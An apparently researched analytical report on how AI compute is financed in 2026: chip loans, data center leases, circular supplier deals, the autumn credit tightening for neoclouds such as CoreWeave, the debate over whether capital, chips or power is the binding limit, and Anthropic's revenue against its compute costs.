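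This explains why lenders to weaker companies want a strong guarantor. Investors led by Apollo and Blackstone financed Big Sky, the $35 billion purchase of Google's AI chips for Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed the residual value of about 85 percent of that deal and a little under three-quarters of a $63 billion successor, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. Nvidia later announced a partnership with Apollo, Blackstone and other investors to raise more than $500 billion for its customers. At the time of the announcement, it wanted to cover no more than 25 percent of a project, but investors have asked for more. None of them has committed to raise any of the money, so the $500 billion is a target and should not be counted as available funds.

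Chip loans let a company build far faster than its revenue would allow. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that CoreWeave took in $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $9.4 billion on capex, most of it borrowed. Interest came to $640 million, about a quarter of its revenue. About $15 billion of its $35.6 billion debt is due by the end of 2028. If it cannot refinance that debt, it will have to repay it out of rental income and buy fewer chips. Rising rents have helped such borrowers in 2026, because older chips have kept more of their value than the Yarrow example assumes.

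### Long leases

In a typical data center lease, the landlord borrows money to build the site and connect it to power, and the tenant fills it with chips. The tenant commits to paying rent for much longer than the chips will last. Oracle has signed $288 billion of data center leases that have not yet begun, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Once all the leases have started, Oracle will owe roughly $17 billion a year in rent, and it will need to fill each building with new chips about three times over the lease.

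The landlord's lenders want to know that the tenant can pay for the whole term, which is hard for a young company to show. A stronger company can guarantee the lease. ServerNews' *Помимо циклических сделок NVIDIA теперь раздаёт партнёрам и «кредиты доверия»* describes one such guarantee by Nvidia. An unnamed partner put about $470 million in escrow and already had a contract to sell its cloud capacity. If the partner stops paying, Nvidia owes $860 million over five years but can use the building itself or rent it out. The guarantee let the partner lease a site it could not have gotten on its own credit.

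### What the large totals count

Published totals for AI debt range from a few hundred billion dollars to several trillion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $687 billion | Goldman Sachs | AI-related debt that borrowers worldwide sold to groups of investors from January to 3 November 2026 |
| $1.2 trillion | Moody's | Hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet obligations that resemble debt, more than $820 billion of them for sites under construction |
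| $1.65 trillion | Nikkei | Five US companies' off-balance-sheet leases and long-term orders for chips and servers |
| $1.7 trillion | Goldman Sachs | The five hyperscalers' lease commitments, about three-quarters of them for leases that have not begun |
| $1.9 trillion | Goldman Sachs | The five hyperscalers' other purchase commitments, such as cloud capacity, servers and power |

The $687 billion is new borrowing over ten months, while the other four totals are promises outstanding on a given date. ANI reports that the five hyperscalers themselves issued $296 billion, or 43 percent, of the $687 billion. Reuters, using data from the financial firm LSEG, reports that the same five companies issued $370.7 billion of bonds up to 4 November. LSEG's figure may be higher because it includes bonds that Goldman Sachs did not attribute to AI.

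The Moody's and Nikkei figures come from *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026). Ma calls the obligations "hidden debt" but adds that companies often disclose them in the notes to their accounts and that much of the total will move onto balance sheets as data centers open. Moody's sees no imminent risk to the hyperscalers' investment-grade ratings.

Adding the totals would count some obligations more than once. Rent repays a special-purpose vehicle's debt, so including both would count the same cash twice, and some purchase commitments are already part of the companies' capex plans. Sources can also classify the same deal differently. CNA's *Jitters over AI spending set to grow* reports that Bank of America included Hyperion's $27 billion when it put hyperscalers' 2025 debt at over $120 billion. Eufinger and Sakasai instead placed it in a separate group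 of about $65 billion of off-balance-sheet financing.

In its March 2026 analysis, the BIS calls off-balance-sheet deals "shadow borrowing", meaning obligations that work like debt but mostly stay out of the company's accounts. It gives no total for them and is more concerned with how losses could spread. Banks provide credit lines to the special-purpose vehicles. If a vehicle could not refinance its loans, or if lenders called on a hyperscaler's guarantee, losses could reach banks and insurers that never meant to take on AI risk.

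The pace of building depends more on when payments are due than on their total. If the leases that have not begun run for 15 years on average, they will cost the five companies about $85 billion a year, roughly a tenth of their present operating cash flow. The companies must also pay $685 billion of their purchase commitments by the end of 2027, roughly 70 percent of the operating cash flow they would generate by then at the current rate. They therefore cannot easily cut their 2027 spending even if lenders become more cautious, so a shortage of credit would first reduce their orders for later years.

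### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a chip maker or hyperscaler invests in or extends credit to an AI company, which commits to buying chips or compute from that supplier for several years. The IMF examined 14 such deals in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026). Suppliers, mainly hyperscalers, had invested about $300 billion in financially weaker AI companies. The deals also involved $650 billion of debt, and the suppliers received promises of $1.4 trillion in future purchases.

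The suppliers' investments equal only about a fifth of the promised purchases. Most of the money would have to come from customers, other investors and lenders, and much of it does not exist yet. The IMF warned of "wrong-way risk", in which a failing AI company stops buying from a supplier just as the supplier's shares in it lose their value. In April 2026, the IMF had judged that the effect of a slowdown in AI investment on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it was warning that circular deals could amplify a market correction.

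Nvidia is the company most associated with these deals. Fortune (2026) puts its announced investments in frontier AI developers at nearly $50 billion. Nvidia also promised to buy compute that CoreWeave fails to sell before April 2032, starting with a $6.3 billion order. Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations by the end of October 2026. Up to $105 billion of that backs a single campus in Ohio, which a SoftBank company is building and OpenAI will lease. *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts counted $230 billion of guarantees in August, so the analysts must have used a broader definition.

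The Ohio guarantee helps Nvidia, as the supplier, secure sales of its equipment without paying anything unless the tenant fails. According to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026), the campus is to provide about 4.25 gigawatts for Nvidia equipment only, under 20-year leases. At Epoch AI's price of $21 billion of servers per gigawatt, filling the campus once would take about $89 billion of servers.

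Supporters regard such deals as ordinary supplier credit. Aircraft and car makers have long lent to their customers. A supplier understands its product better than a bank does and can more easily find another user for it, so it can accept risks that a bank would refuse. On this view, AI developers have plenty of customers but too little compute, and the supplier's credit lets them build sooner. Rising rents and Anthropic's unmet demand support this. Nvidia had not had to pay out on any of its guarantees by November 2026, according to *500 Milliarden-Dollar-Versprechen ohne Geldfluss* (2026), though many were too new to have faced a real test. Its investments in AI developers are less than half of one quarter's revenue, so they cannot explain most of its sales.

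Critics think some of the demand would disappear if the supplier stopped lending. Nvidia agreed to rent its own chips back from some customers so that lenders would see a solid contract, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*. Part of the lenders' evidence of demand was therefore Nvidia's own promise to rent. In response to criticism from Michael Burry, Nvidia denied any resemblance to Lucent, a telecom equipment maker that had lent heavily to customers who failed after 2000. Outsiders find it hard to check such claims because companies often disclose little about the terms of their deals. The BIS also warned that borrowers may pledge the same asset to several lenders, Quartz reports.

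Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, said that many neoclouds would lose access to capital without Nvidia's guarantees. Apollo lends to this market and benefits from having a guarantor, but Nvidia's terms support his claim. In November 2026, as credit tightened, Nvidia said that $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds would take effect only if the neoclouds found their own financing and had the capacity running.

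A UBS analyst estimated that a withdrawal by Nvidia could remove $50 billion or more from the market. That would be a severe loss for neoclouds, but it equals about 6 percent of what the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. The effect on the industry depends on whether other buyers want the chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told neocloud executives in October that he could give all of their capacity to Elon Musk. While chips are that scarce, a cut in supplier credit mostly changes who gets them. If chips were plentiful, the same withdrawal would leave some unsold, and the industry would build less compute.

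## Telling whether money, chips or power is the limit now

When a neocloud cannot borrow the money to buy chips, a richer company may buy them instead. The industry as a whole is then still limited by the supply of chips, even though the neocloud is limited by money. In autumn 2026 lenders and shareholders became much more selective, and some chip executives concluded that a shortage of money was now what was slowing AI most. The evidence supports this for companies that must repay their debts from AI data center income, but much less for the largest hyperscalers.

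### The signs of each limit

Each sign of a shortage has at least one other possible cause, so an analyst needs several that agree.

| Limit | Main signs | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies' bond yields rise faster than the government's; borrowers shrink or abandon deals; buyers cancel chip orders | A borrower refuses a price it could afford |
| Chips | Order backlogs grow; memory and rental prices rise | Buyers order more than they need to keep their place in line |
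| Power | Sites wait longer for a grid connection; delivered chips stand idle | Developers apply in several places for one project |
| Politics | Local governments refuse permits or pause construction | Companies drop weak projects and blame the opposition |

The rental price of compute is the most useful single indicator, because it falls when customers run out of money and rent less, and rises when they compete for too few chips. In November 2026, demand for rented AI servers still exceeded supply and prices were rising, according to a Barron's column in Mint. Rents and memory prices had also risen earlier in the year, so most customers for compute could evidently still pay.

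High chip rents do not show whether chips or power are scarce, since customers cannot use a chip without electricity. But if finished buildings stand empty, chips are short, and if delivered chips sit in storage, sites or power are short. The queue of projects waiting for an electricity company to connect them is harder to interpret, because many of the projects will never go ahead. The time between signing a connection contract and first receiving power is a better measure.

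Opposition to data centers became a major issue in the US elections of November 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates that temporary bans on construction could affect 45 percent of planned US capacity, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. A substantial part of that is in Texas, where governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants new permits to require more local control and more concessions from data center owners. Permits already issued remain valid, so her policy would slow later sites more than those already under construction. A limit on building would also keep rents high, so it would look much like a chip shortage in the price data.

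### Epoch AI's 2024 study of physical limits

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4-fold a year until 2030. That would lead to a training run of about 2×10²⁹ operations, as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. The study estimated the largest run that each physical input would allow:

| Input | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
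|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several US regions | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word fragments | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay while each step of training waits for the one before it. More chips cannot remove it, because the steps have to happen in order.

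Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but chips would be 4 times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double that gain, and the run would last 3 times as long. Power would therefore need to grow only about 200-fold (5,000 ÷ 24), to roughly 6 gigawatts.

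The estimated power supply left little surplus. US data centers would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with non-AI work using about 60 of them. If the largest company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

The study did not analyse whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars this required. Its power forecast also depended partly on money, because a company could get much more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead and paid for new power stations. Building plans have since exceeded the forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of 183 gigawatts by 2032 is about six times the power Epoch AI expected to be available for AI in 2030.

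Money and physical inputs could become limits at about the same time. The largest system of 2026 can train a model with 4×10²⁷ operations, so a training run of 2×10²⁹ would need 50 times as much compute. If compute and cost keep growing as they did from 2024 to 2026, a system capable of that run would arrive around 2029 and cost roughly $300–500 billion. Few companies could pay that alone, even if they could get enough power.

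### Why longer lead times look like a shortage of money

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute would grow more slowly even if investors stayed willing to fund it, because each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. A developer can rent up to about $30 million of chips almost immediately, while buying up to $1 billion takes about half a year. Supplying around $300 billion of chips requires new factories, which take four to five years to build.

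The delays add up because investors will probably pay for one increase at a time, waiting to see whether it earns a return before deciding on the next. If a developer makes three tenfold increases, each starting when the last one is running, they take three years with a constant lead time of one year, but six years with lead times of one, two and three years. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

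The size of the effect is uncertain. Another passage of the same article estimates that each tenfold increase adds eight months of lead time, and possibly only four. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, although such a project typically takes one to two years. OpenAI has also made new investments before earlier ones paid off. It has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year as of November 2026, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared there.

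A developer waiting for a data center looks much like one that cannot afford it. Both turn customers away, run fewer experiments and spend less than they had planned. However, the developer that is waiting has plenty of cash, as Anthropic did in mid-2026. Another $10 billion could have bought Anthropic existing capacity at a higher price, but a new site ordered then would still have taken a year or more.

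Long lead times also increase how much money a project needs. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site costs about $17 billion before the servers go in. If a company borrows all of that two years before the first revenue, interest adds $2.8 billion at 8 percent and $5.9 billion at 16 percent. Delays can also disrupt payments. Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a company's control, to postpone payments on a delayed data center in New Mexico, according to *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). Someone who saw only the late payments might conclude that Oracle had run out of cash.

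Money can shorten some of the wait. A company can apply for permits before it has financed a project, or pay a premium for faster construction. There is little evidence on how much time each extra dollar saves, and Epoch AI doubts that companies can save enough time to prevent a slowdown.

### The credit tightening of autumn 2026

The first strain appeared in summer. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* reports that CoreWeave's bankers had to improve the terms of a loan in July to attract enough investors, and that the company paid more than 10 percent. The neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale raised large sums in August and September.

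Investors turned sharply against the neoclouds in the week of 12 October. US government bond yields had recently reached their highest level in two decades, and new figures showed high inflation. On 14 October CoreWeave's shares fell 16 percent and the yields on two of its bonds rose to nearly 15 percent, according to CNBC figures in UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because a buyer pays less for the same interest and repayment. The higher yields show roughly what CoreWeave would have to pay on new unsecured debt, though they don't change what it pays on debt it has already sold.

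Investors can also insure the debt against default, and the price of that insurance gives a rough estimate of the risk:

chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5s ÷ 0.6)

Here s is the yearly price of the insurance as a share of the insured debt, and 0.6 reflects the usual assumption that lenders lose 60 percent of their money in a default. The result overstates the true risk of default because sellers of the insurance also charge for bearing that risk.

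The next table applies this formula to prices reported by Wallstreetcn's *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* for 14 October, KSL's *Private credit roundup* for 16 October, UA.News for 5–6 November and *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* for 1 December. For 25 November, The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* gives the chance of default directly. The yields are for several different CoreWeave bonds, so small differences between rows mean little.

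| Date in 2026 | Yield on CoreWeave's bonds | Yearly price of insurance | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Nearly 15% | 8.8% | 52% |
| 16 October | 15–16% | About 12% | 63% |
| 5–6 November | Over 16% | Up to 12.9% | 66% |
| 25 November | 18% | Not given | Over 70% |
| 1 December | 16.2% | 11.7% | 62% |

Other data center borrowers also had to pay more. By 28 October, at least 18 data center deals had gone ahead at yields of 10 percent or higher, according to Bloomberg figures in *Unternehmensanleihen*. One was a loan of over $5 billion to the neocloud Volta at about 11 percent. Even the safest data center bonds yielded close to 7 percent, up from less than 5 percent at the start of the year.

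OpenAI had trouble selling shares in the same weeks. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. On 30 October the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by then (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity there.

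OpenAI had enough cash for 2026 even with a smaller round. The company said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, nearly three times the $45 billion it reportedly expected to use up during the year. The shortfall matters more for the computing it has promised to buy later in the decade. In early December OpenAI was still struggling to close the $20 billion round, according to *CoreWeave Aktie*, which gives a third-hand account of *Financial Times* reporting.

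Several companies postponed or reduced stock market listings. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, withdrew its listing in October, and another neocloud, Lambda, lowered the sum it hoped to raise. 聯合新聞網 reported that Nscale's chances of listing in November had faded by the end of October, but about two weeks later the Barron's column described it as still "forging ahead". It is unclear whether Nscale's listing was delayed or only in doubt.

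QTS, a data center operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had a better credit rating than the neoclouds but still failed to sell all the debt it offered. It opened an $800 million sale on 26 October and expected to set a price within days, according to Ámbito's *Blackstone*. By 13 November it had settled for about $300 million. Of this, $100 million was seven-year debt at 2.45 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with roughly 1.6 points for a ten-year bond in April. The other $200 million was a bank loan that the lenders had not yet priced.

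Some investors already held as much QTS debt as they could take, and others wanted a higher yield. *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* in The Business Times reports that Blackstone refused to pay a higher yield because doing so could have made its other borrowing more expensive. QTS had planned to use the $800 million to replace existing bank debt, which it could keep instead. The smaller deal therefore shows that lenders had become more cautious, but not that QTS had to stop building.

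Lenders still had money to lend. Direct-lending funds, a kind of private credit fund, raised $129 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the most for that period since at least 2016. Yet their estimated lending in the third quarter was 28 percent lower than a year earlier, partly because borrowers could refinance more cheaply elsewhere. The investment firm Carlyle warned that AI compute could require about $1 trillion of private credit, more than half of what the private credit industry now manages.

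### Who could still raise money

Several companies raised far more than QTS had sought while credit was tightening.

| Company | Money raised | When | Who or what supports repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $40 billion of debt for AI chips | Late October | Satellite internet, rocket launches and AI |
| Microsoft | $25 billion of bonds | Late October | Software and cloud services |
| Oracle | $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares | Early November | Software and cloud services |
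| Anthropic | About $93.5 billion from its share sale | November | Shareholders have no right to repayment |
| CoreWeave | $4.35 billion loan | Early December | Rent from Meta |

Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He said SpaceX got its loan because of its satellite internet and launch businesses. Musk competes with the neoclouds. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, it was unclear whether investors had agreed on a price when he called the deal closed. SpaceX also depends on AI more than his explanation suggests, since AI brought in $7.56 billion of its $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter.

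Large bond sales can be a sign that companies expect a shortage of capital, even though the sales succeed. Microsoft sold bonds the day after publishing its September-quarter results, its first such sale since 2017, but it did not need to borrow for its current spending. It had positive free cash flow that quarter despite $45 billion of capex, and it repaid almost $5 billion of debt. Oracle had said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, but it returned to the bond market in November. Meta wrote in a filing that it had enough capital for its current needs and should raise more before other companies absorbed what was available.

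### Testing whether money limits only some companies

According to Musk, money limits companies that depend on AI data centers, and presumably chips and power limit everyone else. Bond prices broadly support the claim about money. On 1 December, CoreWeave's 2031 bond yielded 16.2 percent and Amazon's 5.5 percent, according to figures from a single source in *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Over three months, the typical gap between Oracle's bond yields and US government bond yields had widened by 1.78 percentage points, compared with only 0.15 points for four large cloud rivals. Most of the rise in the rivals' borrowing costs therefore came from a general rise in interest rates.

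The clearest comparison is between two kinds of CoreWeave debt. In early December, one of its ordinary bonds yielded about 16.7 percent, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. At the same time, its bankers were offering a loan secured on chips that CoreWeave would run for Meta, whose rent would cover the repayments. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, and the final interest rate was 3 percentage points above the benchmark, 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本* reports. Early discussions had suggested a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent. The operator and the kind of chips were the same, so most of the difference in borrowing costs came from the collateral and Meta's promise to pay.

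This refines Musk's account. A neocloud can still build for a tenant whom lenders trust, but it struggles to finance capacity for a weaker tenant or customers it has not yet found. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of orders at the end of September, so it did not lack demand. Up to $22.4 billion of that came from OpenAI, which had its own trouble raising money. CoreWeave's shares fell about 7 percent after hours on a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, almost 20 percent below its internal forecast for the quarter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

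Interest costs alone do not explain why neoclouds are short of money. By Epoch AI's formula for yearly cost, $21 billion of servers that last five years cost $5.1 billion a year at 7 percent interest and $6.4 billion at 16 percent. The increase is only 25 percent because most of the yearly cost is repaying the purchase price. H100 rents rose by more than that over the winter of 2025–2026, so a neocloud could afford 16 percent if rents stayed high. Lenders worry that rents will fall and that CoreWeave will be unable to refinance its debts. The research firm CreditSights expects CoreWeave to use up around $80 billion of cash over three and a half years.

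Three cases fit the division less well. Anthropic depends entirely on AI revenue and still held the largest initial public offering in history. Its shares fell below the sale price but by 3 December stood 45 percent above it. Shareholders can profit from growth as bondholders cannot, which helps explain why stock investors bought while bond investors held back. Oracle has a large software business and still pays much more than Amazon to borrow. Meta can still raise money, but the rating agency S&P Global changed its credit outlook from stable to negative on 30 October, citing negative cash flow and uncertain capital spending plans.

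Money constrains hyperscalers much less. Goldman Sachs expects their capex to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, against operating cash flow of $1.1 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn. Without borrowing, they could still raise capex by more than a third from 2026's roughly $800 billion, compared with the planned increase of about half. They would have to stop dividends and share purchases, and weaker members such as Oracle would have to cut more. A closed bond market would therefore slow the group's capex growth considerably but not stop it.

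There is good evidence that chips limit the hyperscalers. Chip rents are rising, and late deliveries have already made Microsoft lower its 2026 capex plan. The evidence that power limits them is weaker. Epoch AI's forecast that power would run short first is two years old, and prices have since risen more clearly for chips and memory than for power. The Barron's column argues that the bottleneck has moved from equipment and energy to capital and politics. But it also reports that demand for AI servers exceeds supply, which is hard to explain if equipment is no longer scarce.

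Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, disagrees that capital limits only weaker companies. In October he called it the biggest constraint on AI and said many investors had no idea what they were investing in. Lip-Bu Tan, who runs Intel, also named capital and its cost as the main challenge ahead. Both men sell chips and can see which customers have difficulty paying. Hock Tan also has to find lenders for the large purchases that Broadcom guarantees, so he deals mostly with customers who need help to borrow. Analysts at Bank of America said instead that capital remained ample for companies with investment-grade ratings and for projects backed by suppliers.

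How much compute the industry loses depends on which companies are short of money. CoreWeave spent $30.65 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, about 6 percent of what the four largest hyperscalers spent, and richer companies may buy any chips it gives up. Its spending rose from $9.4 billion in the second quarter to $14.5 billion in the third, just before credit tightened. Given the lead times, any reduction would appear mainly in 2027 or later.

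### Readings that would show the limit moving

| Change | Readings that would show it |
|---|---|
| Money becomes easier for neoclouds | CoreWeave sells unsecured bonds near June's yield of 9.7 percent; neoclouds complete their listings |
| Money begins to limit hyperscalers | The safest data center bonds yield over 8 percent; Amazon's or Alphabet's yields rise much faster than the government's; a hyperscaler cuts capex because of financing |
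| Money limits the whole industry | Buyers cancel chip orders, deliveries get faster and rents fall |
| Power or permits replace chips as the limit | Chip deliveries get faster, but chips wait for sites and rents stay high |

The 8 percent level comes from Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, who says new data center bonds would become much harder to sell at that level. The safest ones were at nearly 7 percent in late October, about one point below it. Further increases in general interest rates could close that gap even if lenders did not change their view of AI.

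Forecasters see the greatest danger for the industry after 2026. Goldman Sachs warns that tighter credit could leave chip makers with a gap in orders in 2027 and 2028. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing to rise to $685 billion in 2027 and then fall by 23 percent in 2028. Money would probably be the limit if even the newest chips became cheaper to rent and their makers had unsold stock. A fall in borrowing alone would not prove that money had run short, because companies with more revenue need to borrow less. A fall in chip rents alone would not prove it either, because newer chips could have made old ones less valuable.

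## Checking whether AI developers' revenue covers their compute

A developer whose revenue covers its compute can keep growing even if lenders and shareholders stop funding it. Anthropic nearly reached that point in the first nine months of 2026, when it took in $33.2 billion and made an operating loss of $1.3 billion. The compute it has promised to buy will be harder to cover, since much of the bill will fall due whether or not customers keep spending. OpenAI seems much further from covering its costs, though it publishes less about them.

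### Reading the accounts from the top down

The table subtracts one kind of cost at a time from Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, the case with the most detail available.

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving paying customers | $2.4 billion |
| Partner fees and marketing | About $3.1 billion |
| Research, training, administration and other running costs | About $11.5 billion |
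| Operating result | -$0.7 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $0.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | $3.4 billion |

Comparing revenue with the cost of serving customers shows whether each sale earns money by itself. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after this cost, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Another 19 cents went to marketing and to the cloud companies that resell Claude. The scarcity of compute probably helps the margin, because a company with more demand than compute has few idle chips. Anthropic warns that margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

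Research and training used up the remaining revenue and a little more, but losses have become small compared with sales. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists an operating loss of $551 million on revenue of $41 million in 2023, and of $8.06 billion on $4.59 billion in 2025. Anthropic lost more than $13 for every dollar of revenue in 2023 and $1.76 in 2025, when a $1.5 billion legal settlement added to its costs. In the first nine months of 2026, it lost 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

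Anthropic's net loss for those nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but about $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. For example, an investor might lend $1 billion with the right to swap the loan for shares that are worth $1 billion when the loan is made. If the company's value then triples, the shares are worth $3 billion, and the company must record the extra $2 billion as a loss. The loss falls on other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of a more valuable company. The charge has appeared every year since 2023, Hindustan Times reports, and has no bearing on whether customers pay for compute.

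Cash flow can look better than the operating result. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of the year despite the operating loss. One reason is that Anthropic pays staff partly in shares, which is an expense but uses no cash. It also earned over $1 billion of interest on its cash, according to *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch), so roughly a quarter of the operating cash flow was interest on money from investors.

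Anthropic's capital expenditure was tiny because the company rents most of its hardware, but Tully reports that it will buy the chips for some data centers that others operate. Its free cash flow could then turn negative while its operating result still looks healthy, as happened with the invented developer Tansy.

Future commitments come last, because most of them are not yet in any of these lines.

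### Profitable models in a loss-making company

A developer can make a profit on every model and still lose money every year, because it pays for the next model while it sells the current one. Sorrel, an invented developer, trains one model a year and sells it the following year. Each model brings in three times its training cost, and serving it to customers takes a third of that revenue. Each new model costs four times as much to train as the last. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

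| Year | Revenue | Serving | Training the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | -2 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 16 | -8 |
| 4 | 48 | 16 | 64 | -32 |
| 4, if training costs stop growing | 48 | 16 | 16 | +16 |

Every model returns twice its training cost after serving, yet the yearly loss quadruples. The general rule is:

yearly result = (m − g) × training cost of the current model

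Here m is the revenue left after serving costs for each dollar spent on training, and g is the factor by which training costs grow from one model to the next. Sorrel loses money because its m of 2 is less than its g of 4. Its investors can reasonably cover the losses while m stays above 1, since training costs will eventually stop growing and the company will then be profitable.

The risk lies in the last and largest model, which costs $64 billion. If it brings in no more than its predecessor's $32 billion in revenue, Sorrel loses the other $32 billion. That loss is larger than the $21 billion profit the three earlier models made together.

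Anthropic does not publish revenue by model, but its company-wide figures allow a rough estimate of whether its models repay their compute. Its total compute bill for 2025 was $7.33 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it kept about $10.8 billion after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. The models it developed in 2025 therefore probably repaid their compute within months, although some of the 2026 revenue came from models that Anthropic was still training that year. Counting all $12.65 billion of its 2025 operating expenses, including salaries, would lengthen the payback to about seven months.

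Profit per model overstates a developer's financial health if the developer has to keep training new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, only about two months after Fable 5.1. If customers leave whenever a rival has a better model, much of the research budget is a cost of keeping existing revenue. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less favorably with rivals'. If that explanation is right, a developer that cut research to show a profit might not stay profitable for long.

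### Compute costs outgrew revenue in the third quarter

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | About 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | -$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | -$0.6 billion |

The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. Protos (2026) points out that compute costs rose about 77 percent and revenue 47 percent between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew more in dollar terms.

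Anthropic said it returned to an operating loss mainly because it secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year contracts. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) also lists a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter. The effect of expensive compute is easier to see in the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes such charges and fell from 19 to 15 percent.

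If both growth rates continued, compute would cost more than Anthropic's entire revenue by the second quarter of 2027:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2026 | $25 billion | $18 billion | 70% |
| First, 2027 | $37 billion | $31 billion | 85% |
| Second, 2027 | $54 billion | $55 billion | 102% |
| Third, 2027 | $79 billion | $97 billion | 123% |

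Anthropic would lose money well before then because of its other costs. Excluding the donation charge, those costs were about a third of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If they stayed at that share, operating losses would total about $70 billion over the four quarters.

This outcome is unlikely. The projected compute bill for the year is about $200 billion, nearly three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in that time, so Anthropic would have to find most of the compute at short notice. By the third quarter of 2027 it would be paying for compute at a rate of $390 billion a year, more than half of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026.

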